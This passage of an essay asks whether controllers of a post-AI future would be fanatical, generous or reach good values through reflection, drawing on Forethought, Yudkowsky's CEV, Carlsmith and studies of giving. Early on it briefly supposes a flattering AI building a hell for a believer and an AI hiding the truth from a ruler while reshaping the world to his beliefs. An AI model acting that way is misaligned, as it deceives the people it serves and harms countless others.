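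Fanatical creeds typically forbid questioning and treat doubt as evil. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects that some people will want an AI "to help me promote that religion, not to help me question it". This resistance to change and fanatics' wish to punish are the two reasons Althaus's earlier post gives for worrying about fanaticism more than ordinary selfishness.

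The premise about punishment is the most speculative. No serious theologian is known to have proposed building a hell, and most Christians and Muslims would consider it blasphemy, because they believe that judgement belongs to God. The worry is about people who misread their own religion, or who want to make their scriptures come true. A flattering AI system might even do this for a believer without being asked. Officially atheist regimes have also tortured their enemies on a huge scale, as Stalin's did in the Gulag. If the premise about punishment is true, the result could be far worse than extinction, but even if it is false, the other three premises imply that fanatics would waste whatever they controlled.

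A sadistic ruler might be satisfied with a few victims, or accept something else in exchange, but a fanatic who believes that billions deserve pain has a reason to punish every one of them. In this respect conviction seems more dangerous than cruelty, though a sadist who adopts that belief could have both motives and still think of himself as virtuous.

### Whether better knowledge would dissolve false creeds

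Many fanatical creeds depend on factual claims, for example about racial differences or the course of history. Someone who learned that these claims were false would lose much of their reason for holding the creed. There is some evidence that even firmly held false beliefs can be corrected. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that conversations with an AI system lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even among strong believers. But the participants could change their minds without admitting that they had devoted their lives to something terrible, as a fanatic might have to.

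Althaus and co-authors imagine the leader of a theocratic state who gains access to superintelligent AI in 2040. He has had thousands of people tortured and executed. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities and that his enemies had mostly been right. Althaus and co-authors doubt that he would want to know this. An AI devoted to his interests might decide to protect him from the truth and make the world fit his beliefs. It might also try to work out what he would want if he were more the person he wished to be, and conclude that he wished to be more devout.

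This is a strong reason to think that he would never begin to reflect, but a weaker reason to think that reflection would fail. Idealised reflection would by definition remove any false belief about God or history, but it might not remove the wish to punish. Someone could know every fact about why a murderer killed and still think that the murderer deserved to suffer.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that terrorists wise enough to build a safe superintelligence might also be humble enough to let it improve on their values. One reply is that a fanatical group could steal or copy the technology without learning any humility. Fanatical regimes have built rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming more open to evidence.

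Some fanatical governments have become more moderate. China's leaders replaced Mao's policies with much more pragmatic ones, but only after he died. A ruler who used AI to live forever, or to enforce his creed after his death, would prevent this kind of change. One suggestion is to tell fanatics that if they are right, more knowledge can only confirm it, which might lead some of them to agree to an honest inquiry. That might persuade believers who are sure the inquiry would support them, but probably not those who think it is a sin to question their beliefs.

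## Whether abundance and security would make controllers generous

Sadists and committed fanatics are a minority. A more typical controller would look after himself, his family and his friends first, and care a little about everyone else. He might still use the future's resources well, because he would run out of things to buy for himself.

### The argument from diminishing returns

The argument starts from the fact that people soon satisfy their selfish wants. A second house improves someone's life less than the first did, and a fiftieth hardly improves it at all. Altruistic wants fade much more slowly, since curing a thousandth child of malaria does about as much good as curing the first. Most people also want to help others at least a little. As they get richer, they should therefore eventually get more satisfaction from giving away another million dollars than from spending it on themselves,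 and from then on they would give away everything extra.

Forethought's essay on convergence sets out this argument and accepts part of it. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano have made related cases for optimism. Shulman thinks a very rich civilisation could be kind at almost no cost, so people would buy good deeds to ease their consciences, much as some now buy carbon offsets. Christiano expects patient people to gain influence. He also argues that altruists might create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1 per cent of its resources, because few other people would have a reason to fill the universe with happy lives.

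A simple formula shows how the argument works. Let c be what a person spends on himself, g what he gives away, and a the strength of his altruism. His satisfaction is:

u = ln(c) + a·g

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of his own spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. An extra dollar spent on himself adds 1/c, while a dollar given away always adds a. He therefore spends on himself until 1/c falls to a, at c = 1/a, and gives away the rest.

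If 1/a, the most a person keeps for themselves, is $10 million, someone with $5 million gives nothing, someone with $20 million gives half, and someone with $1 trillion gives 99.999 per cent. Weaker altruism only raises the level of wealth at which giving starts. A person who cared a thousand times less about others would keep the first $10 billion, but with $1 trillion would still give away 99 per cent.

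The result changes completely if he also has a selfish want that never fades. Let s be his spending on it and b its strength:

u = ln(c) + b·s + a·g

If b is even 1 per cent larger than a, a dollar spent on s always satisfies him more than a dollar given away. He spends 1/b on ordinary comforts and the rest on s, and gives nothing away however rich he becomes. A very rich person's extra money therefore goes to whichever want diminishes most slowly as he spends on it, which may have nothing to do with helping anyone. Forethought's essay accepts the argument only in this weaker form.

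Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the extreme example of a single ruler who controls $100 trillion. His satisfaction from ordinary goods rises with the square root of what he spends on them. He also wants simulations of himself and, 5 billion times less strongly, civilisations full of happy people. However much he has spent on either of these, another dollar adds as much satisfaction as the one before. He therefore spends $400 on ordinary goods, almost $100 trillion on the simulations, and nothing on the happy civilisations.

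Even without the simulations, this ruler wouldn't be generous. His altruism is so weak that he would give nothing away until he had spent 10²² dollars on himself, 100 million times what he owns. If his satisfaction rose with the logarithm of his spending instead of the square root, he would stop at $200 billion and give away the other 99.8 per cent of his wealth. So the claim that even weak altruism is enough depends on how quickly selfish satisfaction levels off, which nobody has measured for someone who owns a planet.

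### Wants that might never be satisfied

The desire for digital copies of oneself is the clearest example of a selfish want that might not fade with abundance. A person who thinks of a copy as himself might value 2,000 blissful copies twice as much as 1,000. Nobody can buy such copies yet, so we have little idea how many people would want them, though the desire sounds eccentric today.

A ruler's desire for a longer life is less of a threat to generosity than it seems. A human body uses about 100 watts, so living for 100 trillion years would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. A ruler who only wanted to outlast the stars could do so and still give away nearly everything. Only one who valued every additional year as much as the first, without limit, would have a reason to hoard galaxies to live longer.

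Some rulers have seemed to want unlimited monuments to themselves. Saparmurat Niyazov, who ruled gas-rich Turkmenistan until 2006, built a gold-plated statue of himself that turned to face the sun, and in 2005 he reportedly ordered hospitals outside the capital to close. Forethought's essay describes hypothetical people who want more and more shrines to themselves, or who collect galaxies as others collect coins. But monuments to oneself usually need an audience, so a ruler might tire of building them where nobody would see them.

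People also want to rank above others, and economists call the things that give them rank positional goods. Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 students and staff at Harvard in the 1990s. About half said they would accept half as much real income if it meant earning more than the people around them. Two rival controllers who each wanted the larger palace could spend everything they had without either getting ahead. They could avoid this by agreeing to build at half the size, which would leave their ranks unchanged and free half the resources. A sole ruler would already have the highest rank, so this is one selfish want that concentrated power might satisfy, unless he also wanted to surpass past rulers.

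Ideological wants may be the most likely to grow without limit, because one person can enjoy only so much comfort, while a belief about what the universe should contain applies to every galaxy. The worst case is a fanatic who wants to punish billions of people. A gentler ruler might want every planet left in its natural state, or ever more people to worship his god. He would feel generous, and might give up many comforts for his cause, but the result could be worth very little to anyone else.

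A want that fades slowly is much less dangerous than one that never fades. Suppose new technology offered pleasures so good that our first person cared a thousand times more about his own spending. In the first formula, he would stop spending on himself at $10 billion instead of $10 million. That is half of a $20 billion fortune, but a negligible share of the wealth of someone who owned a galaxy.

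People with linear preferences, whose wants never fade, might also end up owning most of the resources. Someone who is easily satisfied has little use for a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled, and would trade it for something nearby and certain. Forethought expects such people to sell most of what they own to buyers with linear preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that altruists would be about ten times as common among those buyers as in the whole population. But if only 1 person in 1,000 were an altruist of this kind, 99 out of 100 buyers would still want something else.

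### Whether richer people give more

The very rich give away a small share of their income, whereas under the first formula they would give away nearly all of it. Forethought's essay on convergence estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5 per cent real return, they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth, but they give only about $50 billion, or 6 per cent of that.

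The formula also implies that the share people give should rise steeply with wealth. Someone with $1 billion, a 5 per cent return and typical giving would give $3 million a year and keep $47 million. Someone with $100 billion and the same preferences would also keep $47 million, and would give away 99 per cent of his $5 billion return. But Moorhouse and MacAskill report very little correlation between how rich people are and the share they give. Some people do behave as the formula implies, but they are unusual. Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, is famous for giving away more than $8 billion and keeping about $2 million.

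The 6 per cent figure probably makes billionaires look more selfish than they are. They reinvest most of their returns, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think philanthropy might make up 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend. Some plan to give the rest away later, as Warren Buffett has promised to do with more than 99 per cent of his fortune. A patient altruist would also save. But many founders keep their shares because they want to control their companies, and that desire for control might not fade in someone who held power over the future.

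Forethought points out that people today behave roughly as if they set aside a fixed share of their money for good causes. They very rarely give more in total when they learn that one charity does far more good per dollar than another. Americans have given about 2 per cent of GDP to charity each year since the 1970s, even though income per person has more than doubled. If controllers behaved the same way, becoming a million times richer would make their gifts a million times larger but leave the share unchanged.

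Some psychologists have argued that wealth makes people behave worse. In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues published seven studies linking higher social class to unethical behaviour. In one, observers watched 152 cars approach a pedestrian at a crossing in California. All the drivers of the cheapest cars stopped, but close to half of the drivers of the most expensive ones did not. In another, 129 students compared themselves with people at either the top or the bottom of society. The researchers then offered them sweets from a jar and said the rest would go to children. Students led to feel superior took about twice as many as the others.

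These results have not held up well. An expensive car doesn't prove that its driver is rich. The psychologist Gregory Francis also argued that seven successes out of seven were implausible with such small samples. When Minah Jung and colleagues repeated the driving studies in 2023, they did not find the same link. In 2015 Martin Korndörfer, Boris Egloff and Stefan Schmukle examined large representative samples, some with more than 30,000 people, and found that people of higher social class were more likely to give to charity and to volunteer, and gave a larger share of their income. Counting only donors can give the opposite impression, because it leaves out the many poor people who give nothing.

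James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop deliberately misdelivered envelopes to randomly chosen rich and poor households in a Dutch city, who didn't know they were in a study. Some envelopes visibly contained cash, and others contained a bank transfer card that only the intended recipient could use. Rich households returned substantially more of the envelopes. But poor households were under more financial strain, and the cash was worth more to them. After adjusting for this, the researchers found no difference in how much the two groups cared about other people.

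This supports the first step of the argument, that money matters less to people who already have plenty. It also suggests that wealth doesn't much change the strength of altruism, a in the formula. But posting a stranger's letter takes only a few minutes, so the experiment can't show how much of a fortune anyone would give up.

Rich people may also differ from poor people in ways that made them rich. Studies of lottery winners avoid this problem, because luck decides who wins and how much. In 2006 Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green reported on a survey of 342 American winners. Larger prizes made people more opposed to inheritance taxes and perhaps slightly more opposed to redistribution, but didn't change their broader views about inequality. Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald followed British winners over time and found that they moved towards right-wing parties and became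 less egalitarian, more so after larger wins. Most of these wins were small. People can also oppose a tax without being selfish, since they might prefer to choose the beneficiaries themselves.

A more direct test of generosity is somewhat encouraging. Ryan Dwyer, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues studied 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from a wealthy couple, with almost no conditions. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 on charity. The researchers asked half of them to keep their spending private, and those people were about as generous as the rest. But all the participants knew that researchers would see their choices, and having just received a gift may have put them in a giving mood. Most of what they spent on others also went to people and causes other than charities, and a ruler who gave in the same pattern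 would mainly enrich people he already knew.

### Whether security makes people more tolerant

Wealth and security don't always go together. Stalin ruled a sixth of the world's land and still feared plots. A controller who expects an attack may spend every extra resource on defence, and so never have enough. The argument from diminishing returns therefore works best for a controller whom nobody can threaten. Security might also change what people value in a way that wealth alone does not.

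The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel made the best-known case that abundance and security make people more generous. They used the World Values Survey, which has covered about a hundred countries since 1981. As countries industrialise and then move to services and knowledge work, their people tend to become less traditional and more secular. They also shift from "survival" values, which put physical and economic safety first, to "self-expression" values, which include trust, tolerance of minorities and a wish to have a say. Inglehart and Welzel think that people who take survival for granted are freer to care about other things.

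According to Inglehart, people form these priorities mainly when they are young. In 1970 he analysed surveys from six western European countries. Among people over 65, those who put order and stable prices first outnumbered those who put free speech and participation first by more than ten to one. Among the youngest adults, who had grown up after the war, the two groups were about equal. If Inglehart is right, a ruler who spent his youth in danger and became safe at sixty would probably keep his old priorities. Security would have more effect on the values of people who grew up under him, but their values would matter only if he let them take over.

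The economist Benjamin Friedman argues in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that growth matters more than the level of income. He says that people judge their lives against their own past and against other people's lives. When most people are living better than they used to, they worry less about who is ahead of them and are more willing to treat minorities and the poor fairly. When incomes stagnate, they guard what they have. He links the American civil rights laws of the 1960s to the long post-war boom, and the spread of racial segregation laws in the 1890s to hard times. He concedes that the Great Depression doesn't fit, because Americans responded to it with the New Deal, which helped the poor.

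On Friedman's account, an AI-driven economic boom could make people unusually tolerant while they were deciding how to divide up space, provided most people shared in the gains. The effect would fade once growth slowed. It might never affect a controller who already owned everything, since he couldn't become noticeably richer.

There is also a good deal of evidence against both theories. Germany's economy recovered quickly in the 1930s while the Nazis stepped up their persecution of Jews, and China's has grown enormously since the 1980s without its rulers giving up their monopoly on power. In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed four decades of the World Values Survey and found that countries' values had moved further apart. Western countries became much more accepting of things like divorce and homosexuality, while acceptance in Africa and Asia stayed level or fell, even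 though many Asian economies grew quickly. Such comparisons are difficult because people in different countries may understand the same question differently.

The Gulf monarchies are rich and look after their citizens well, but their values have stayed fairly traditional. Inglehart and Welzel argue that this is because oil money doesn't change how people work, so it doesn't give them the independence that comes with education and skilled jobs. Income from AI might be similar, since people wouldn't have to work for it either. Forethought's essay also raises the possibility that liberal values spread partly because societies that held them did better economically, an advantage that could disappear once human labour is worth nothing.

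Tolerance is also not quite the same as generosity, since a secure person may be happy to have foreigners as neighbours without wanting to give them anything. Security probably makes persecution less likely, which would help a controller meet the least demanding standard, avoiding atrocities. The evidence that security would lead a controller to spend resources on others is much weaker.

### Controllers millions of times richer than we are

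Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the people who make society's decisions after advanced AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. No experiment has tested an increase close to that size, but existing differences in wealth cover part of the range. The median American household had about $193,000 in 2022, and the richest people have more than a million times as much. They still keep much of it, which is a reason to doubt that becoming another million times richer would make them more generous.

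There are two reasons to be careful with this comparison. First, many billionaires became so rich because they cared more than most people about building and keeping a fortune. The same could be true of whoever ends up controlling the future, but an heir or an elected official might be different. Second, a billionaire today may save partly because he has already bought everything he wants, and advanced technology would give him many new things to buy, such as copies of himself or a thousand extra years of life. But the technology would also make helping others much cheaper, so a ruler who wouldn't give up a tenth of his income to end poverty might give up a billionth.

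Even a very small share could be enough to meet a moderate standard. If a controller had a million times the output of today's world economy and gave away 0.01 per cent, other people would receive a hundred times today's output. If shared well, that would probably give everyone alive today a life close to common-sense utopia. This is the best part of the case for optimism, because it requires only that the controller is at least slightly generous and doesn't use the rest of his wealth to do harm, even if his selfish wants never run out.

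The same generosity looks much worse by the near-best standard. If a controller gave away 6 per cent of the 20 billion galaxies that humanity might reach, the remaining 18.8 billion would go to other uses. On a linear view of value, almost all of the possible good would be lost unless those uses were also good. Many owners could do better by agreeing to contribute to shared moral goals, but a sole ruler would have nobody on Earth to make such an agreement with.

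### Who would benefit from their generosity

Even a controller who gave away almost everything might not give it impartially. About 5% of American charitable giving goes to international causes, and about 25% goes to religion. Forethought uses the example of a nationalist who values a benefit to his own nation 100 times as much as the same benefit to the world. If neither concern weakens as it is satisfied, he would give everything to his nation.

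Much then depends on whether a ruler's favourites can be satisfied. If he cares about the 50 million people who now live in his country, he will soon have given them all they could want, and may start helping foreigners. But if he wants as many compatriots as possible, he can keep creating new ones until he has filled every galaxy. The same is true of a ruler who wants more believers or descendants.

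A ruler who loved all of humanity could still neglect most of the beings who matter morally. Forethought suggests that people might especially value the welfare of minds like their own, even if very different minds could get more joy or freedom from the same resources. Such a ruler might fill space with happy humans and achieve only a small part of the value that was possible, or treat digital workers as tools for making humans happy.

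People's treatment of animals gives some idea of how far kindness extends in rich and secure societies. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion farmed land animals a year. Most people in rich countries could stop buying chicken with very little sacrifice. Many of them dislike cruelty to animals, so they already have the weak altruism the argument requires, but most of them still buy chicken.

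## Whether reflection would lead different people to good values

Some people who buy factory-farmed chicken would probably stop if they thought about it long enough. Someone who controlled a large share of the future might likewise start with poor values and reach better ones by reflecting. Real rulers may never reflect seriously, or may ignore their advisers, and fanatics often refuse to question their creed. But suppose a controller did reflect in an idealised way, with all the facts, unlimited time and no errors of reasoning. If everyone who did this ended up with good values, it would matter much less who was in control.

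### Two ways to reflect

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that an AI should work out what people would want after reflection and act on it. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but wouldn't get him the diamond. Fred's "volition" is what he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was.

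The AI would apply the same idea to all of humanity by studying people's minds and predicting what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. Being more like the people they wish they were matters when someone's desires conflict. Suppose Fred plans to murder Steve out of hatred but claims it's because Steve is dangerous. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan once the hatred faded, his volition doesn't include the murder.

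The AI would act only where these predicted wishes agreed. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of people could outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent. The AI would also need more agreement to steer towards one particular future than to prevent one. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI shouldn't make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but it might stop them from destroying it. If the predictions were too chaotic, it should shut down safely instead of guessing. Yudkowsky meant this procedure only as a starting point, since the AI would also work out what procedure people would prefer and could switch to that one.

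In the long reflection, an idea developed by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, people reflect on their values themselves instead of relying on predictions of what they would conclude. Ord describes three stages in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity first reduces the risk of extinction and other permanent disasters to a low level and keeps it there. It then takes as long as it needs, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best, while avoiding irreversible steps. It tries to create that future only after this reflection.

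With advanced AI, the reflection might take far less than centuries. Preventing irreversible steps in the meantime could be harder. If one group started settling distant galaxies during the debate, the others might have to join in or lose their chance at those galaxies. Hanson has objected that a long reflection would require a world government able to stop everyone who didn't want to wait. That government would itself be a controller, and people would have to trust it to accept the result of the reflection.

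### How much convergence would be enough

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, ask whether future decision-makers will reach moral convergence that is "widespread, accurate, and motivational". Moral convergence means people with different starting views come to hold the same one. It is widespread if most people with power come to share the view, accurate if the view avoids all major moral mistakes, and motivational if they act on it. People who agreed on a mistaken view could waste the future without anyone objecting, and agreement on the right view would change nothing if people didn't care about it.

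This kind of convergence would make even a dictatorship fairly safe. Suppose 95 in 100 people would reach the right view after reflection and act on it. A random person who became dictator and reflected would then have a 95 per cent chance of trying to create the best future. They would probably succeed unless some earlier decision had made it impossible. If only 1 in 100 people would do so, the chance of a dictator trying would be 1 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that convergence will be so widespread, though even some people who deny that there are moral truths expect something like it.

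### What present agreement shows

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disputes are about facts. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society. Better information could settle that dispute, and careful reflection would remove plain errors of logic. If most moral disagreement comes from mistakes like these, people may be closer to sharing the same values than they seem.

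Forethought's essay on convergence accepts that reflection would remove some disagreements but argues that it could expose others. Health and wealth help with almost any aim, so people can agree about them while wanting different things in the end. Suppose one person thinks a good life consists of pleasure and another thinks it consists of getting what one wants. Today both would vote for better hospitals. If they could redesign minds, the first might create beings in constant bliss who wanted almost nothing, and the second might think those lives nearly worthless.

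People may also agree partly because they have thought so little. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. Forethought compares reflection to a random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction. The expected distance between two walkers grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart on average. One reader objected that nothing justified using two dimensions, and Moorhouse agreed that he had chosen them to suit a diagram, though the walkers would also separate in ten dimensions.

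A more important assumption is that nothing draws the walkers towards any particular view. Suppose they start at the correct view and take random steps of length 1. After 10,000 steps, they will typically be about 100 steps away. But if they also move a tenth of the way back after each step, they will typically stay about 2 steps away, however long they continue. So the random walk shows how far views could drift if nothing drew people towards a particular view, but not whether something does. Advanced technology could add to the drift, because people might alter their minds in very different ways before they had finished thinking.

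### What moral progress shows

Past moral progress is some evidence that reflection tends to move people in the same direction. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that many societies have moved the same way over the last few centuries, away from slavery, torture and the subjection of women and towards democracy and equal rights. Biological evolution is too slow to explain this, and he thinks that pointing to changes in culture mostly restates what needs explaining. He argues instead that moral truths exist and that people are gradually recognising them, as a few reformers see past the prejudices of their time and persuade others.

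Forethought gives three other explanations for the spread of liberal values. They may have spread in a single wave, and different values could easily have spread instead, for example if Germany had won the Second World War. They may have spread because they helped industrial economies, an advantage that AI could end. Or global trade may have given countries reasons to conform. People with modern values will also tend to think that the world has improved over time, since they judge the past by those values. A total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might see more decline than others do. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, more than a billion people might now live in the United States, and on this view the missing lives are an enormous loss.

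The abolition of slavery is a good test of these explanations, because it was a huge change that powerful people had strong reasons to resist. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery largely because its Caribbean colonies had become less valuable. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still thriving when Parliament banned it in 1807. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost the country nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. If that estimate is even roughly right, economic interest can't be the whole explanation, and moral conviction must have mattered a good deal.

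That conviction may still have depended on luck. Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many Britons disliked slavery long before anyone organised a campaign against it. In his account, the American Revolution prompted the campaign by making Britons worry about their country's moral reputation. MacAskill used Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that abolition was not inevitable. The bishop Gregory of Nyssa condemned slaveholding in the fourth century, so the moral argument existed for about 1,400 years before it led to a mass movement.

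Britain wasn't alone in turning against slavery, which might suggest that abolition was likely anyway. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, and enslaved people in what is now Haiti rebelled in 1791 and won their freedom. But American and British reformers read one another's work and shared much of the same religion, so they didn't reach their conclusions independently. Britain then pressed many other countries to follow its example. Some governments later returned to forced labour on a vast scale, as in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Gulag.

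This debate is only indirect evidence about idealised reflection. Even if the campaign against slavery began by luck, everyone might still have rejected slavery given full information and unlimited time, and luck might have affected only when they did. The history shows that moral arguments can persuade a country to give up something profitable. It also shows that clever and educated people can ignore a good argument for more than a thousand years, so a few decades of reflection may not be enough.

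Enslaved people also helped to free themselves, through revolts and books such as Olaudah Equiano's 1789 autobiography. Forethought therefore doubts that whatever caused past progress will help those who can't protest, such as farmed chickens or people who don't exist yet. This is a strong objection to relying on ordinary politics, but a weaker one to relying on idealised reflection, because someone with full information would know what chickens feel even though they can't protest.

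In a comment on the post by MacAskill and Moorhouse, a reader suggests that progress could continue even if most people never look for moral truths, because the few who do could gradually influence everyone else over many generations. Moorhouse answers that mistaken views might spread more easily than correct ones. The reader replies that a steady push towards the truth would still help if a view's popularity were unrelated to its truth. That seems right, but those few people would have to find the truth and have enough time to persuade the others before someone locks in a mistake.

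### If there are moral truths

If moral realism is correct, careful thinkers should tend to discover the same moral truths, much as mathematicians agree on proofs. Forethought accepts that convergence is more likely in this case but doubts that people would be motivated to act on what they discovered. If moral truths don't depend on what humans want, following them could mean doing things that most humans would find bizarre. For example, the best possible future might contain only blissful minds that nobody alive today could understand or become, and people who discovered this might still prefer a future with their grandchildren in it.

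Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people. Internalists think that anyone who really believes stealing is wrong must be at least somewhat less willing to steal. Externalists think that someone could believe it and not care. Forethought argues that if internalism is right, people may avoid learning moral truths that would make them give up things they love, and if externalism is right, they may learn the truth and carry on as before.

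Avoiding the truth is mainly a problem for real controllers, because someone who refuses to learn it hasn't completed idealised reflection. But even someone who reflects perfectly might not care about the truth. A ruler without empathy might understand exactly why cruelty is wrong and feel no reluctance to be cruel. Even if internalism is true and the ruler must feel some reluctance, a stronger desire could outweigh it. Huemer's reformers are some evidence that moral discoveries can motivate people. But abolitionists asked people to extend a familiar kind of concern to more human beings, and a very strange truth might be much harder to care about.

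The moral philosopher Derek Parfit was more hopeful. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, considered the same arguments and were free of distorting influences. He worried about apparent exceptions such as Nietzsche, who sometimes praised suffering, and tried to show that they were confused or didn't really disagree. He also argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories support the same principles, and compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides.

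Under one of these theories, the right principles are those everyone could rationally choose; under another, those nobody could reasonably reject; and under the third, those that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Even if Parfit is right that all three lead to the same principles, people still have to know what it means for things to go best. One person might answer that the universe should contain as much happiness as possible, and another that it should contain wisdom, beauty or untouched nature. Parfit's argument gives some reason to expect agreement about murder and promise-keeping, but much less reason to expect it about how to use 20 billion galaxies.

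Professional philosophers haven't converged on an ethical theory so far. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 37 per cent favoured theories based on virtue, 32 per cent duties, and 31 per cent consequences. Derek Parfit spent decades looking for a satisfactory theory of how many people there should be, and never found one. But he pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that very few people had ever worked on ethics without relying on religion, so the subject was still young. A few thousand philosophers working for a century have done only a tiny part of what idealised reflection would involve, so their disagreement is only weak evidence about where it would end.

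### If there are no moral truths

If antirealism is correct, there is no moral truth that could put people off by being strange, but reflection may not lead people to the same values. On a simple version of this view, an outcome is better from someone's perspective if and only if she prefers it. Other people are very unlikely to end up with exactly her preferences, since most of them care especially about their own lives and families. On a more sophisticated version, an outcome is better from her perspective if she would prefer it after idealised reflection, so what matters is whether such reflection would give different people the same preferences.

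Forethought argues that reflection probably wouldn't lead different people to good values, because a moral view has too many details that facts and logic leave open. Two people who both decide that only happiness matters still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of mind produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has ever had. Small disagreements on these questions could make one person's ideal future almost worthless to the other. Other moral views leave even more to decide, such as how to weigh happiness against knowledge or beauty.

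Suppose a complete moral view has to answer 20 independent questions. If two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each, they have only a 12 per cent chance of agreeing on all 20 (0.9²⁰). If the chance of agreeing on each is 50 per cent, the chance of agreeing on all 20 is about one in a million. One principle can answer many real moral questions, so the answers are not independent and these figures are probably too pessimistic. Some disagreements would also make little difference to the value of the future.

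Shared human nature might lead people to similar values when they reflect. All humans are drawn to some states and try to avoid others, such as pain, so antirealists could converge on creating the states that attract minds most strongly. In reply, Forethought points out that people often value things that don't feel attractive, such as exhausting exercise or sad films, and that addicts can crave things they don't value. Even so, most people think that agony is bad and joy is good.

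Some readers of the essay expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what they want. If most people ended up with this wish, they could help one another even without sharing any other values. Forethought compares this hope to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be his best friend forever, because both people could change beyond recognition. The comparison is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that the wish would disappear, since many adults keep caring about old friends whose values have changed.

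### Who decides how to reflect

All of this assumes that idealised reflection has a definite result for each person. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts this. He compares people with an imaginary robot that has the goal "maximise paperclips" written into its code. Engineers could make the robot much smarter and still check that its goal was the same. Humans have no goal written down in this way, only a tangle of desires, habits and principles that reflection has to turn into a consistent set of values, so nobody can check the result against values the person already had.

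Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, which he says are a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. The real Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious or gone mad. The real Joe would by definition agree with galaxy Joe if he became him, but a brainwashed person would also agree with the brainwashers.

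The order of experiences could also matter. Suppose a certain novel contains no false statements but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. Someone who read it early might reject every later argument for helping others, while someone who read it last might already have good answers to it. To predict the result of a person's reflection, someone has to decide whether and when she reads the novel. Carlsmith considers three ways to make such decisions, and finds problems with all of them:

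- The facts could decide. But if facts can't tell people what to want now, having all the facts wouldn't tell them either. They would still have to choose how much weight to give to simple principles and how much to strong intuitions.
- The person's present wishes could decide. But people have conflicting wishes about how to reflect, just as they have conflicting wishes about everything else. They can also be wrong about which method to trust, and some would choose one that protected their present beliefs from any challenge.
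- The wishes that the person would have after reflection could decide. But this is circular, like asking a group to choose a voting system by using the best voting system. Many methods would also approve of themselves. If someone brainwashed a person into wanting only paperclips, the person might afterwards praise the brainwashing for opening their eyes.

Yudkowsky's proposal relies partly on people's present wishes, because the AI predicts what they would want using the method they now wish it to use. He hoped that people could use a poor starting method to choose a better one. But he also recognised that different starting methods might lead to different final ones, each of which would be best by its own standards. If so, whoever chose the starting method would influence the final values, even if they tried hard to be neutral.

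One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggests small steps. People could first remove obvious problems, such as the threat of war, and then let their slightly wiser selves choose the next step. Carlsmith thinks this is reasonable. It would let people stop before they became incomprehensible to themselves, as galaxy Joe did. But the reader admits that even early steps could favour some of a person's conflicting desires over others, and that small steps wouldn't avoid the hardest choices later.

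Carlsmith also thinks some vagueness about what he would value after reflection may be tolerable. Nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald, but some men clearly are. Likewise, almost none of the people he might become would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks, even if they disagreed about other things. Most people's reflection might therefore rule out many atrocities without identifying a near-best future. This is less reassuring about a fanatic, whose wish to punish might survive however he reflected.

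If there is no neutral method, a controller can't leave all the responsibility to his future self. Carlsmith mentions a friend who was upset by the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend doesn't have to accept what that self wants. A decent ruler could use this freedom to reject a monstrous conclusion, but a cruel ruler could also use it to reject a kind one, and on this view he wouldn't necessarily be making a mistake.

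### Whether only humans would converge

Forethought considers both almost no convergence and very broad convergence more likely than what many people expect, which is that humans would agree with one another after enough reflection but not with aliens or AI systems. If a near-best future is a narrow target, similar brains and upbringings would not be enough to lead everyone to the same one. Something outside human nature would have to do that, such as arguments that any intelligent being would find convincing, or some quality of good experiences that makes anyone who has them recognise their value. Either of these could also lead aliens and AI systems to the same target.

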